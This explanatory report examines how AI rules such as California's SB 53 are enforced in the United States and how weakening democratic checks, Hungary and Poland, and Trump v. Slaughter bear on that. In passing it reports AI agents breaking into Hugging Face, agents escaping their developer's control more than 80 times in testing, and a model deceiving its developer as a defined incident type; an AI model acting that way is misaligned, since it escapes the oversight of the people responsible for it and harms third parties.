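# Whether weaker democratic checks in the United States would change how AI regulation is enforced

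## How AI rules are enforced in the United States and which checks that enforcement needs

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute and no federal agency dedicated to regulating AI. It relies instead on older laws that apply to every business, a few narrow federal statutes, a growing body of state law, and the right of injured people to sue. Federal agencies, private plaintiffs and state attorneys general (the states' chief legal officers, who can sue companies under state law) enforce these rules. Few of them can force a company to comply without a judge's order, and the public enforcers depend on legislatures for their powers and money. Enforcement therefore depends on checks and balances, the powers that let Congress, the courts, the president and the states limit one another. When those checks weaken, the likelihood that a rule is enforced can change even if its text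 stays the same.

States wrote most of the AI-specific law because the federal government did not. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) counts one state AI law in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024. The Trump administration proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation and threatened to withhold federal funds from states that ignored it, but Congress rejected the proposal. The White House tried again in March 2026 with a national framework that urged Congress to create no new regulator, shield developers from liability and preempt state AI laws, which means displacing them with federal law, according to *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* (MacCleery, 2026). By October, companies had begun to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework from President Trump, according to *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*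 (Duball).

### The rules that exist

Much of AI enforcement in the United States relies on general consumer-protection law. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, and on November 16, 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used it to sue OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The case centers on a July attack in which about 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Boone (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT.

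At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive practices. In 2025 it demanded information from large technology companies about the safety of their companion chatbots (Faegre Drinker, *California's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments*, 2025). Congress designed the FTC as an independent agency, so that the president could not fire its heads at will. The Supreme Court heard a challenge to that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

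Federal statutes aimed at AI are few and narrow. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC enforces the removal requirement, and federal prosecutors bring the criminal cases.

State AI laws go further. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Other state laws deal with chatbots. California's SB 243 (2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to keep a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. It also gives injured users a private right of action, which lets them sue under the statute themselves.

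Even without an AI statute, an injured person can claim damages from whoever caused the injury under tort law, which is largely made by judges. Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) mentions one such suit, which alleges that ChatGPT guided a teenager to suicide.

### SB 53, from statute to compliance

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a good example to trace through the enforcement process because it is recent, specific and already in dispute. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to "large frontier developers," companies that build such models and had revenue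 above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The company must also publish a report with each new model, send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, and report any "critical safety incident" within 15 days.

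*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law lets companies choose their own risk practices, since they hold most of the expertise, and gives public bodies the means to check what the companies claim. A developer must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its assessments, but those duties do not require it to commission a third-party audit, which is a check of its safety claims by a body outside both the company and the government.

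At this first stage, elected politicians can stop a rule. Newsom vetoed SB 53's more ambitious predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 lists the concessions lawmakers made before it passed, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Congress could still preempt the law. SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of California's if the federal one is at least substantially equivalent, but the office must withdraw that acceptance if the federal standard no longer meets that test.

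SB 53's penalty section, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, allows only the Attorney General to sue to collect penalties. A large frontier developer that breaks the law faces a civil penalty, a fine that requires no criminal conviction, of up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026) has the same wording, and *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) still gave $1 million as the maximum in September 2026. The penalty section does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they have some duties under the act, such as reporting incidents. Whistleblowers who suffer retaliation can sue for themselves, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes. If the Attorney General decides not to sue,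 nobody else can collect the penalty. Lawyers call that decision non-enforcement, the executive's choice not to apply a law that is in force.

An enforcer also has to find out what happened. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, did this using public documents. In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI promised to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. According to Forlini, the company then released a GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers, and the Midas Project alleges at least three violations. OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies and points to evaluations it published under a different internal framework.

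Most of the evidence is not readily visible to the public. Incident reports and internal risk summaries go to California's Office of Emergency Services, and SB 53 exempts them from the state's public-records law. The exemption protects trade secrets and security, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether officials have a serious report and are not acting on it. From January 2027, the office must give the Legislature and the governor an anonymized, aggregated report each year.

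Developers do not have to report some events to the office. Citing Politico, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the July attack on Hugging Face fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain why. Two of its four branches require death or bodily injury, another requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and the last covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, itself disclosed the attack and later asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation.

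Bonta's office also opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, which he announced in the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A company can slow an investigation by disclosing little. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered with "a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted messages, and that it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's account of the filing, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. OpenAI told Boone that it had engaged constructively with the office and would continue to do so. When a company and an investigator disagree about how much a subpoena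 covers, a court has to settle the dispute.

The lawsuit that followed shows how much discretion an enforcer has over which law to use. The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public-nuisance provision, which addresses interference with rights that a community shares. It does not cite SB 53. The penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so 400 proven violations by one defendant would equal a single maximum penalty under SB 53. But the Unfair Competition Law covers conduct that SB 53 does not, and Bonta is also seeking restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something).

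Private groups can use the same law in a more limited way. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits ask a San Francisco court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Private plaintiffs must show standing, which means a concrete injury of their own that the court can remedy, but a state attorney general suing under the law does not have to.

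A judge then decides the case and can dismiss it, find no violation or set a low penalty. An appeals court can reverse that decision. Courts can also strike down the rule itself. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, has sued in federal court to block another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argues that the law takes its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment and compels speech in violation of the First. The legal commentator Sokhansanj considers AB 2013 modest but thinks the suit is worth watching because companies could reuse its arguments against other transparency laws. SB 53 is an obvious target because it also requires developers to publish information. xAI's case is now on appeal, and the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, has joined a brief defending AB 2013.

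A company that wins this way has used a constitutional check as intended. At this stage, the process needs judicial independence, which means that judges can decide without threat or reward and that their rulings are routinely obeyed.

The last stage of enforcement is compliance. A company that loses in court may pay and change its conduct, settle on easier terms, or appeal and ask the court to suspend the order in the meantime. If it refuses to comply, the judge can hold it in contempt and impose further fines. Judges have no police force, so they ultimately depend on other officials to carry out their orders.

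### Why the odds of a penalty matter as much as its size

Economists have a simple model of when rules deter, which in its modern form goes back to Gary Becker's work on crime in 1968. A firm that weighs only money complies when

C < p × F

where C is the cost of complying, p is the probability that the firm ends up paying a penalty if it breaks the rule, and F is the size of that penalty.

The probability p is the product of the probabilities of the stages above: someone discovers the violation, the enforcer sues, the court rules against the firm, and the firm pays. In the example below, compliance costs $400,000 and the penalty is $1 million, the maximum under SB 53. Every figure except that maximum is illustrative. The two columns differ only in how willing the attorney general is to sue.

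| | Willing enforcer | Reluctant enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| The violation comes to light | 80% | 80% |
| The attorney general then sues | 90% | 30% |
| The court then rules against the firm | 90% | 90% |
| The firm then pays | 95% | 95% |
| Probability of a penalty (p) | 61.6% | 20.5% |
| Expected penalty (p × F) | about $616,000 | about $205,000 |
| Cheaper course for the firm | Comply | Break the rule |

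The statute, the courts and the maximum fine are the same in both columns. A drop in one row is enough to change the firm's decision, and a drop of the same proportion in any other row would have the same effect.

The example also shows the effect of the Legislature's cut in the maximum penalty. If compliance costs $400,000 and the penalty is $10 million, the firm keeps complying until the probability of being penalized falls below 4 percent, but a $1 million penalty raises that threshold to 40 percent. A low maximum therefore makes a law depend much more on a reliable enforcer and reliable courts.

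Real firms consider more than fines. A $1 million fine is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, and it seems unlikely to drive any company's safety policy by itself. Multiple violations, an injunction that delays a product or a loss of customers' trust could each cost far more. But most of these costs also depend on someone discovering the violation and acting on it, so they tend to fall as p falls.

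### Less regulation, shifted power and broken limits

Enforcement can fall even when democratic checks are working. For example, SB 53 could go unenforced from next year because the Legislature repealed it, which would be a policy choice to regulate less. Congress could pass a statute that preempts it, which would lawfully shift power from the states to Washington. Or a company could refuse to obey a court order to comply, and the officials who should carry out the order could decide to ignore it, which would breach legal limits. The company's incentives might look much the same in all three cases. The cases differ in who made the decision, whether the law gave them the authority to make it, and whether anyone could review or reverse it.

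Policy choices are the most common of the three. Examples include the smaller penalty in SB 53 and Newsom's veto of SB 1047. Policy choices can also favor more regulation. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Bonta and a state senator have introduced a bill to slow AI development.

Some events are hard to classify as a weakening of checks because the law is in dispute. Those who think the Constitution already gives the president control of the FTC see the removal of a commissioner as returning power to its lawful holder, while others see it as a breach of the limits that Congress set. President Trump's executive order against state AI laws raises a similar problem, since a president can ask Congress to preempt those laws but cannot enact preemption alone. A court ruling can settle which side is legally right, but not whether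 the result is good for enforcement.

MacCleery argues that weak AI rules are the predictable result of a decades-long effort to dismantle the democratic institutions that could have produced strong ones, and she mostly blames campaign money and lobbying. She cites Colorado, where lawmakers removed the duty of care, the ban on algorithmic discrimination and the impact assessments from the state's AI Act after more than 150 industry lobbyists had reportedly worked against it. If donors decide which policies a legislature can consider, calling the result a policy choice makes it sound more democratic than it is. But Colorado's elected lawmakers changed the law by voting, and the next legislature can vote to change it back. Counting every defeat for regulation as a democratic failure would make it impossible to distinguish ordinary political losses from cases in which an official has broken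 a legal limit.

Weak checks can also make enforcement selective without reducing it. The table covers the case of too little enforcement, where p falls for every firm. Under selective enforcement, p depends on who the firm is, so a favored company can ignore a rule while a disfavored one faces the full penalty for the same conduct. A firm may then find it cheaper to buy goodwill than to comply.

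An OpenAI spokesperson made a complaint of this kind about California, telling Boone that the state's suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Constantin notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. The complaint is weak evidence of bias so far, because an office with limited staff has to choose which company to pursue first, and the attack on Hugging Face was OpenAI's. OpenAI can also put its objection to a judge, but that protection depends on the judge being independent.

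Arbitrary enforcement is worse in one respect, because the penalty then has little to do with conduct. The simple formula applies only if a firm that complies is safe from penalties. Otherwise, the incentive to comply depends on how much compliance lowers the risk. Suppose the same illustrative firm has a 60 percent chance of a $1 million penalty if it breaks the rule and a 30 percent chance of the same penalty if it complies. Compliance now saves it only $300,000 on average and still costs $400,000, so a firm that weighs only money will stop complying even though the government is punishing as many violators as before.

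## Whether checks and balances are weakening, and what happened to regulation elsewhere

Political scientists call it democratic backsliding when officeholders gradually weaken elections, rights or limits on power. The main projects that measure it all recorded a decline in the United States in 2025, with Congress's checks on the president weakening much more than the courts'. Scholars disagree about how far to trust these measurements, and about whether a president damages democracy by taking firmer control of the government. Hungary and Poland, where governments weakened checks earlier, offer some evidence of what happens to regulation afterwards.

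### What the indices measure

The most detailed measurements come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. According to the V-Dem Steering Committee's *Release statement for version 16 of the V-Dem dataset*, five or more experts on a country typically rate each indicator, such as how impartially officials follow the rules, and the project combines these ratings into indices from 0 to 1. Its Liberal Democracy Index covers both elections and limits on the government. The US score fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025 (uncertainty range 0.51 to 0.62). Among 25,464 yearly country scores since 1789, the committee found only 36 larger one-year drops.

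*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) breaks the index into its parts. Legislative constraints, meaning how far Congress and other oversight bodies question and investigate the executive, fell from 0.86 to 0.61, the lowest level in more than a century. The report calls this a loss of one-third, although it is 29 percent. Judicial constraints, meaning how independent judges are and how far the executive obeys them, fell from 0.90 to 0.84, the lowest since 1900.

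The legislative score is based on expert ratings. On a scale from 0 to 4, the rating for whether the legislature investigates the executive in practice fell from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025. The rating for oversight by bodies other than the legislature fell from 3.2 to 1.4.

Two less prominent indicators are closer to daily enforcement. One rates whether laws are transparent and officials enforce them predictably, and the other rates whether public administration is rigorous and impartial. Both fell significantly, which Nord and colleagues attribute partly to the politicization of justice, mass departures of civil servants and the dismantling of internal watchdogs. These ratings matter more than the overall score to a company deciding whether to obey an AI rule, because they relate directly to how likely a violation is to be penalized.

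Freedom House, a research group in Washington, scores countries differently. Outside analysts study each country, regional specialists check their conclusions, and both groups agree on a final score with Freedom House staff. A country can earn up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties. *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) gave the United States 32 and 49, for a total of 81, down from 84 a year earlier. Among countries rated Free, none lost more points in 2025, and only one other lost as many. Dawn's *US earns its lowest-ever score on freedom index* (2026) lists legislative dysfunction and growing executive dominance among the reasons. According to Democracy Without Borders, the United States has lost 12 points over 20 years, while the average European Union country has lost 4.

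Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* puts both sets of scores beside those of the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a research company:

| Year | V-Dem Liberal Democracy Index (0–1) | Freedom House (0–100) | EIU Democracy Index (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.85 | 94 | 8.18 |
| 2015 | 0.85 | 90 | 8.05 |
| 2017 | 0.75 | 86 | 7.98 |
| 2020 | 0.73 | 83 | 7.92 |
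| 2024 | 0.75 | 84 | 7.85 |
| 2025 | 0.57 | 81 | 7.65 |

V-Dem's score for the United States fell by 24 percent in 2025, while the Freedom House and EIU scores each fell by less than 4 percent. Those two scores were already slipping before Donald Trump first took office in 2017, so his presidencies cannot account for the whole decline.

Bright Line Watch, a group of American political scientists, surveys others in the profession several times a year, so it can detect changes that annual indices miss. Respondents' average rating of US democracy, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 67 in November 2024 to 53 by April 2025, then rose to 60 by July 2026, according to Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026). The 568 experts in the July survey rated Poland at 63 and Canada at 88. Asked to describe the American system, 55 percent chose free and fair elections with only moderate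 checks on those in power, 41 percent chose unfair elections with weak checks, and 3 percent chose strong checks.

### Whether the experts are measuring their own mood

All of these figures rest on expert judgment, which can be too pessimistic. Andrew Little and Anne Meng raised this objection in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They looked at facts that anyone can count, such as how often governing parties lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. Experts' scores fell over the same period, possibly because the experts' standards had changed. An expert who reads constant warnings about democracy may give a low mark to conduct that would have passed ten years earlier.

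Carl Henrik Knutsen and other V-Dem researchers replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that countable facts cover only part of what democracy means. A tally of election results, for example, would not show that a legislature had stopped investigating the executive.

The objection is stronger against claims about the whole world than against claims about the United States. In a commentary for the 2026 report, Knutsen and three other V-Dem principal investigators call some of the report's conclusions overstated and criticize its "inflated language." They point out that the average country's score on the Liberal Democracy Index barely moved in 2025, from 0.374 to 0.372, and that 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change. But they call the American drop "the big story" and the largest annual decline in the country's history.

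The pattern of the American scores is also hard to explain by the experts' mood alone. Experts who were merely pessimistic would probably have marked down Congress and the courts by similar amounts, but the legislative score fell about four times as far as the judicial one. The stable scores for elections are weaker evidence, because V-Dem rescores most election indicators only in election years and its 2025 figures still describe the 2024 vote. Nord and colleagues also note, consistent with the ratings, that Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025 while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters. Congress may have given up power, or its Republican majority may just have been content with what the president was doing.

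There is also some evidence of bias. Bright Line Watch adjusts its experts' forecasts for what it calls their "record of excess pessimism." Experts' answers also vary with their political leanings. UCLA Law's *Legal experts say rule of law has hit its lowest point* (2026) describes a survey of 21 federal judges, 113 elite lawyers and 193 law professors, most of whom identified as legal liberals. Only 12 percent of the liberals had confidence in the Supreme Court, compared with 85 percent of the conservatives. Yet 73 percent of the conservatives agreed with the liberals that Trump's second term was more threatening to the rule of law than his first.

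The choice of specialists may also push the answer the other way. Truex, in *Widen Your Lens*, has the impression that scholars of American politics are more optimistic about American democracy than scholars of other parts of the world. Overall, the evidence supports a real decline in checks on the president during 2025, but the size of the decline is much less certain than figures with two decimal places suggest.

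### Competitive authoritarianism or lawful presidential control

The larger dispute is over how to classify the decline. Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, who coined the term "competitive authoritarianism," use it for governments that hold real elections but systematically abuse state institutions to tilt those elections against their opponents. In *Competitive Authoritarianism in America* (2026), they conclude that the United States became competitive authoritarian during Trump's second presidency. Their evidence includes the administration's use of federal law enforcement and regulators to target news organizations, law firms, universities and individual opponents. Using eleven criteria they had earlier applied to 35 governments, they find the American case comparable to Hungary under Viktor Orbán and far milder than Russia or Serbia in the 1990s. They expect the change to be reversible because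 the country's wealth, private sector and civil society greatly strengthen the opposition.

*Authoritarianism, Reform, or Capture?*, an essay written in June 2025 for the journal *American Affairs*, rejects an earlier version of this argument. It says competitive authoritarian governments have compliant courts and legislatures, a captive press and local officials under central control, whereas the United States had independent judges, hostile newspapers and many states run by the opposition. It treats Trump's campaign against the federal bureaucracy as a fight over how the state should work, which critics could call state capture and supporters reform. The essay also notes that authoritarian rulers rarely destroy their own bureaucracies, because they want to use them.

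The essay is persuasive about how much opposition remained, but less so about the bureaucracy. An administration can shrink agencies and still use them, by cutting enforcement staff but keeping enough to pursue the companies it dislikes.

The disagreement over backsliding is partly about constitutional law. Some defend the president's control of the agencies under the unitary executive theory, which holds that the Constitution gives the president full control of everyone who exercises executive power. Nord and colleagues call this theory a "fringe constitutional doctrine." But in *Trump v. Slaughter* the Supreme Court struck down legal protections for the heads of independent agencies. At least three-quarters of Bright Line Watch's experts then classified the ruling as a threat to democracy.

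However, the theory cannot justify everything on the critics' list. It concerns who directs executive officials, and it does not allow the president to disobey a court or take over Congress's power over public spending.

The president's court losses are the best evidence that some limits on his power still hold. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled that an emergency-powers law did not authorize his tariffs. Four federal judges also ruled against his executive orders targeting law firms. Trump responded to the tariff ruling by imposing a new 10 percent tariff under a different law, which Nord and colleagues regard as circumventing the Court. That reading is open to question, since a president who loses under one statute may use another if it gives him the power. How often officials obey court orders has to be judged from other evidence.

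The midterm elections of November 2026 tested the other main check. The political scientist Frances Lee had predicted in September that the president's party would lose seats, as it normally does in midterms. Sides and Lee (2026) revisited her forecast after the vote in *What the midterm showed about American democracy*. Only one midterm in the past hundred years had drawn a higher turnout, Democrats won the popular vote by their widest margin since the 1970s, and Trump accepted the result. Partisan redistricting failed to protect Republicans. In North Carolina, they had drawn a map to win 11 of the 14 House seats, but Democrats looked likely to hold 10.

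Levitsky and Way argued before the midterms that an opposition victory would not prove them wrong, because oppositions sometimes win unfair elections. Poland's governing party lost power in 2023 despite the support of state television, and Orbán was also out of office by May 2026 (NPR, 2026). Their argument makes the theory harder to disprove, but it follows from their definition, which concerns how a government uses state institutions between elections. The midterms are strong evidence against the claim that American elections no longer work, but weak evidence about whether an agency treats the president's friends and critics alike.

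Brechenmacher (2026), in *The Midterm Results Are Not a Clean Bill of Health*, similarly finds that some checks held and others failed. She writes that the decentralized election system and many lower courts held, and that the administration's attempts to prosecute its opponents mostly failed. The checks that failed include the inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, 17 of whom Trump fired. She concludes from research on other countries that a change of government alone rarely repairs a democracy once it has begun to break down. The Democratic victory does change who controls Congress's oversight powers from January 2027.

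### Regulators and courts in Hungary and Poland

Orbán's Fidesz party won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010, enough to rewrite the constitution without any other party. The government soon lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, removing roughly a tenth of them. It also replaced the data protection commissioner's office with a new authority, which ended the commissioner's term almost three years early. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against Hungary over the judges in 2012 and over the commissioner in 2014.

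The commissioner's case is the closest Hungarian parallel to a president's removal of an American regulator. Data protection authorities police much of what companies do with personal data, including its use in AI systems. The court reasoned that if a government can cut a regulator's term short, the threat of removal may lead the regulator to comply with politicians in advance. The court ruled more than two years after the commissioner lost his post, and its ruling did not reinstate him.

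In 2013 Hungary also amended its law to let the government exempt a merger from competition review by declaring it to be of strategic national importance. The government used this power in 2018 for a new foundation that brought together more than 400 pro-government media outlets. The competition authority continued to review other mergers, but it could not review one of the most politically sensitive deals in the country.

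Ordinary regulation continued in Hungary. In 2022 its data protection authority, which had replaced the commissioner's office, fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, then about $800,000, for using AI to detect emotions in recordings of customers' calls. A government can weaken its regulators' independence and still have them enforce technical rules against companies in which it has no political interest. Hungary's experience therefore looks more like selective enforcement than a general collapse of enforcement.

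Poland's Law and Justice party, in power from 2015 to 2023, concentrated on the courts. It took control of the Constitutional Tribunal and created a disciplinary body that could punish judges for their rulings. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend that body, then fined the country €1 million a day when it did not comply.

The pressure on Polish courts also raised doubts about business regulation. Sped-Pro, a freight company, complained to the European Commission that the state-controlled railway company PKP Cargo had abused its dominant position. The Commission rejected the complaint, saying Poland's competition authority was better placed to handle it. Sped-Pro argued that neither the authority nor the courts that reviewed its decisions were independent enough of the government to judge a state-controlled company fairly. In *Sped-Pro v Commission* (2022), the EU's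 General Court annulled the Commission's decision because the Commission had not examined that argument properly. The court did not find that the Polish authority was biased, but the case shows how weaker courts can undermine confidence in a regulator even without proof of wrongdoing.

Another Polish case is harder to interpret. In 2021 the competition authority allowed Orlen, a state-controlled oil company, to buy Polska Press, which owned most of the country's regional daily newspapers. Poland's human rights commissioner challenged the decision over its effect on press freedom. A court suspended the decision but dismissed the challenge in 2022. Critics thought the regulator was serving the government. The approval may also have been correct under merger law, which is mainly about whether a deal harms competition, not who should own newspapers.

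Poland also shows how long it can take to restore courts' independence. A new coalition took office in December 2023 promising to do so, but it lacked the votes to override presidential vetoes, and many of the disputed judges kept their posts.

### Evidence from larger groups of countries

Two countries cannot establish a general rule, and AI laws are too new to have produced enforcement records to compare across many countries. The nearest evidence concerns prosecutors. Anne van Aaken, Lars Feld and Stefan Voigt (2010), in *Do Independent Prosecutors Deter Political Corruption?*, compared 78 countries, measuring prosecutors' independence both in law and in practice. Countries where prosecutors were independent in practice had less corruption among officials.

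The finding fits the deterrence model, since officials who expect friendly prosecutors have less reason to fear punishment. But it is only a correlation, and low corruption may also lead to prosecutorial independence, because honest governments may be more willing to leave prosecutors alone. Corruption by officials also differs from a company's breach of a safety rule, because the government has an obvious interest in ignoring corruption among its own officials.

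Feld and Voigt made a similar distinction for courts in an earlier study, *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence* (2003). Across 57 countries, they found that judicial independence in practice went together with faster economic growth, while independence on paper had no measurable effect. Growth is a very indirect measure of whether regulators do their job, but the result is still a reason not to judge the American system by its statutes alone, because formal protections can stay in place after officials have stopped respecting them.

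### How far the comparison carries over

Hungary's government could rewrite its constitution with the votes of one party, which no American party can do because an amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Federalism matters even more for AI. If a Hungarian government gains influence over a national regulator, there are no regional enforcers with comparable powers to act against companies. In the United States, California's attorney general is accountable to the state's voters and can sue an AI company under state law without federal approval. Nord and colleagues name state governments and state courts among the institutions that can check the federal government.

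The indices are weak evidence about these state enforcers. A fall in V-Dem's legislative score reflects how Congress deals with the president and does not make California's attorney general less likely to enforce SB 53. The Hungarian and Polish cases are a better guide to federal bodies such as the FTC and the Justice Department, whose leaders the president appoints.

The United States is in a weaker position than Hungary and Poland in one respect, because it answers to no outside court comparable to those of the European Union. Those courts could overrule and fine both countries, though their rulings sometimes came too late. If federal enforcement in the United States became selective, the remaining checks would be federal judges, a Congress willing to investigate, and the states. Congress can preempt state laws, but until it does, a state such as California can still sue an AI company that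 federal officials favor.

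## Presidential control of the agencies that police AI

President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, although the law did not let him fire them at will. On June 29, 2026, six Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that he could fire them. Every statute the FTC enforces is still in force, so the effect on AI rules depends on how presidents use the power to fire commissioners.

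### How Congress insulated the FTC

Five commissioners run the FTC when every seat is full. They serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The 1914 statute also gave them for-cause protection, which meant the president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office."

Branch (2026), in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*, explains that Congress hoped long, staggered terms would let commissioners build expertise and keep enforcement steady from one president to the next, and that members of the other party would expose decisions to competing views. Both depended on for-cause protection, because a president who can fire commissioners at will can cut any term short and remove every member of the opposing party.

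The FTC was never fully independent. The president chooses its chair, and the law firm Weil notes that the chair controls much of the agency's daily work and appoints the heads of its bureaus. A new president could therefore change the FTC's priorities quickly, but could not remove commissioners for objecting.

### What the Supreme Court decided

The Court had upheld the same protection unanimously in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner, to replace him with someone friendlier to the New Deal. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for back pay and won. The justices reasoned that the FTC exercised no executive power. They called its work "quasi-judicial" and "quasi-legislative," because it advised courts on antitrust remedies, wrote reports for Congress and filled in the details of a general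 ban on unfair competition.

Rebecca Slaughter relied on that precedent. Trump had nominated her to a Democratic seat in 2018, and Joe Biden later renominated her. Her dismissal letter gave none of the reasons listed in the statute and said only that her service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. A district court ordered her reinstatement and an appeals court refused to suspend the order, but the Supreme Court suspended it and took the case.

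Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion starts from Article II of the Constitution, which vests "the executive Power" in one president and requires him to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Roberts argued that the president needs officers to do this. If he cannot remove officers he no longer trusts, he becomes answerable for conduct he does not control, and voters no longer know whom to blame. This argument is the core of the unitary executive theory.

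In 1789 the first Congress debated who could remove the heads of the new executive departments and settled on the president. Roberts read that decision as recognizing a constitutional power that Congress cannot limit. The Court had taken a similar view in *Myers v. United States* (1926), when it struck down a law requiring the Senate's consent before a president could fire a postmaster.

Last, the majority considered what the FTC does. The agency enforces about 80 statutes, writes binding rules, decides cases in its own hearings and sues companies for civil penalties. The majority held that all of this is executive power and that the premise of *Humphrey's Executor* was therefore false. Roberts called the precedent "a result in search of a rationale," and the Court overruled whatever remained of it. He also rejected the argument that Congress had relied on the precedent for 90 years. He wrote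 that agencies insulated from the president are still subject to politics and often just become more obedient to Congress.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, answered that the Constitution does not mention removal. She argued that the 1789 debate was about whether the president could remove officials at all without express permission from Congress, and that it left open whether Congress could set limits. She pointed to early bodies such as the Sinking Fund Commission, which managed public debt and included the chief justice and the vice president, whom the president could not fire from those offices. Roberts replied that the president could still have removed them from the commission.

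They also disagreed about where a ruling for Slaughter would lead. Roberts thought it would let Congress protect the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and most of the Justice Department in the same way. Sotomayor noted that Congress had been free to try this for nearly a century and had not. That is a good reason to expect Congress would not do it now, but it does not supply the legal limit Roberts was asking for.

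The legal position is now fairly clear, although historians will probably keep arguing about 1789. Because the ruling rests on the Constitution, Congress cannot restore the protection with an ordinary statute. It could instead take powers away from the FTC, but Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, pointed out that a president would have every reason to veto such a bill. Congress may therefore need two-thirds of both houses to take back powers it granted by a simple majority.

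### Why the Federal Reserve is different

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five Supreme Court justices refused to let Trump remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, while she challenged her dismissal. Trump had tried to fire her in August 2025 over an allegation of mortgage fraud, which she denies. The law lets the president remove a governor "for cause," and the government argued that only the president could decide what counted as cause.

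The majority disagreed, holding that courts can review a president's reason for removing a governor, that the reason must meet a "substantial threshold," and that the governor must first receive notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. Without such limits, a president could use any past misstep as a pretext to remove a governor whose votes he disliked. The justices did not decide whether the allegation against Cook was true, and Trump promised to "take appropriate action immediately," according to Semafor's *Supreme Court says Trump can't fire Fed governor*.

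The Court let the Federal Reserve keep a protection that the FTC had just lost. It relied on the example of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 and which operated largely outside presidential control. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in dissent, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. The tension is real because the Federal Reserve also supervises banks and can seek penalties, much as the FTC does with other companies.

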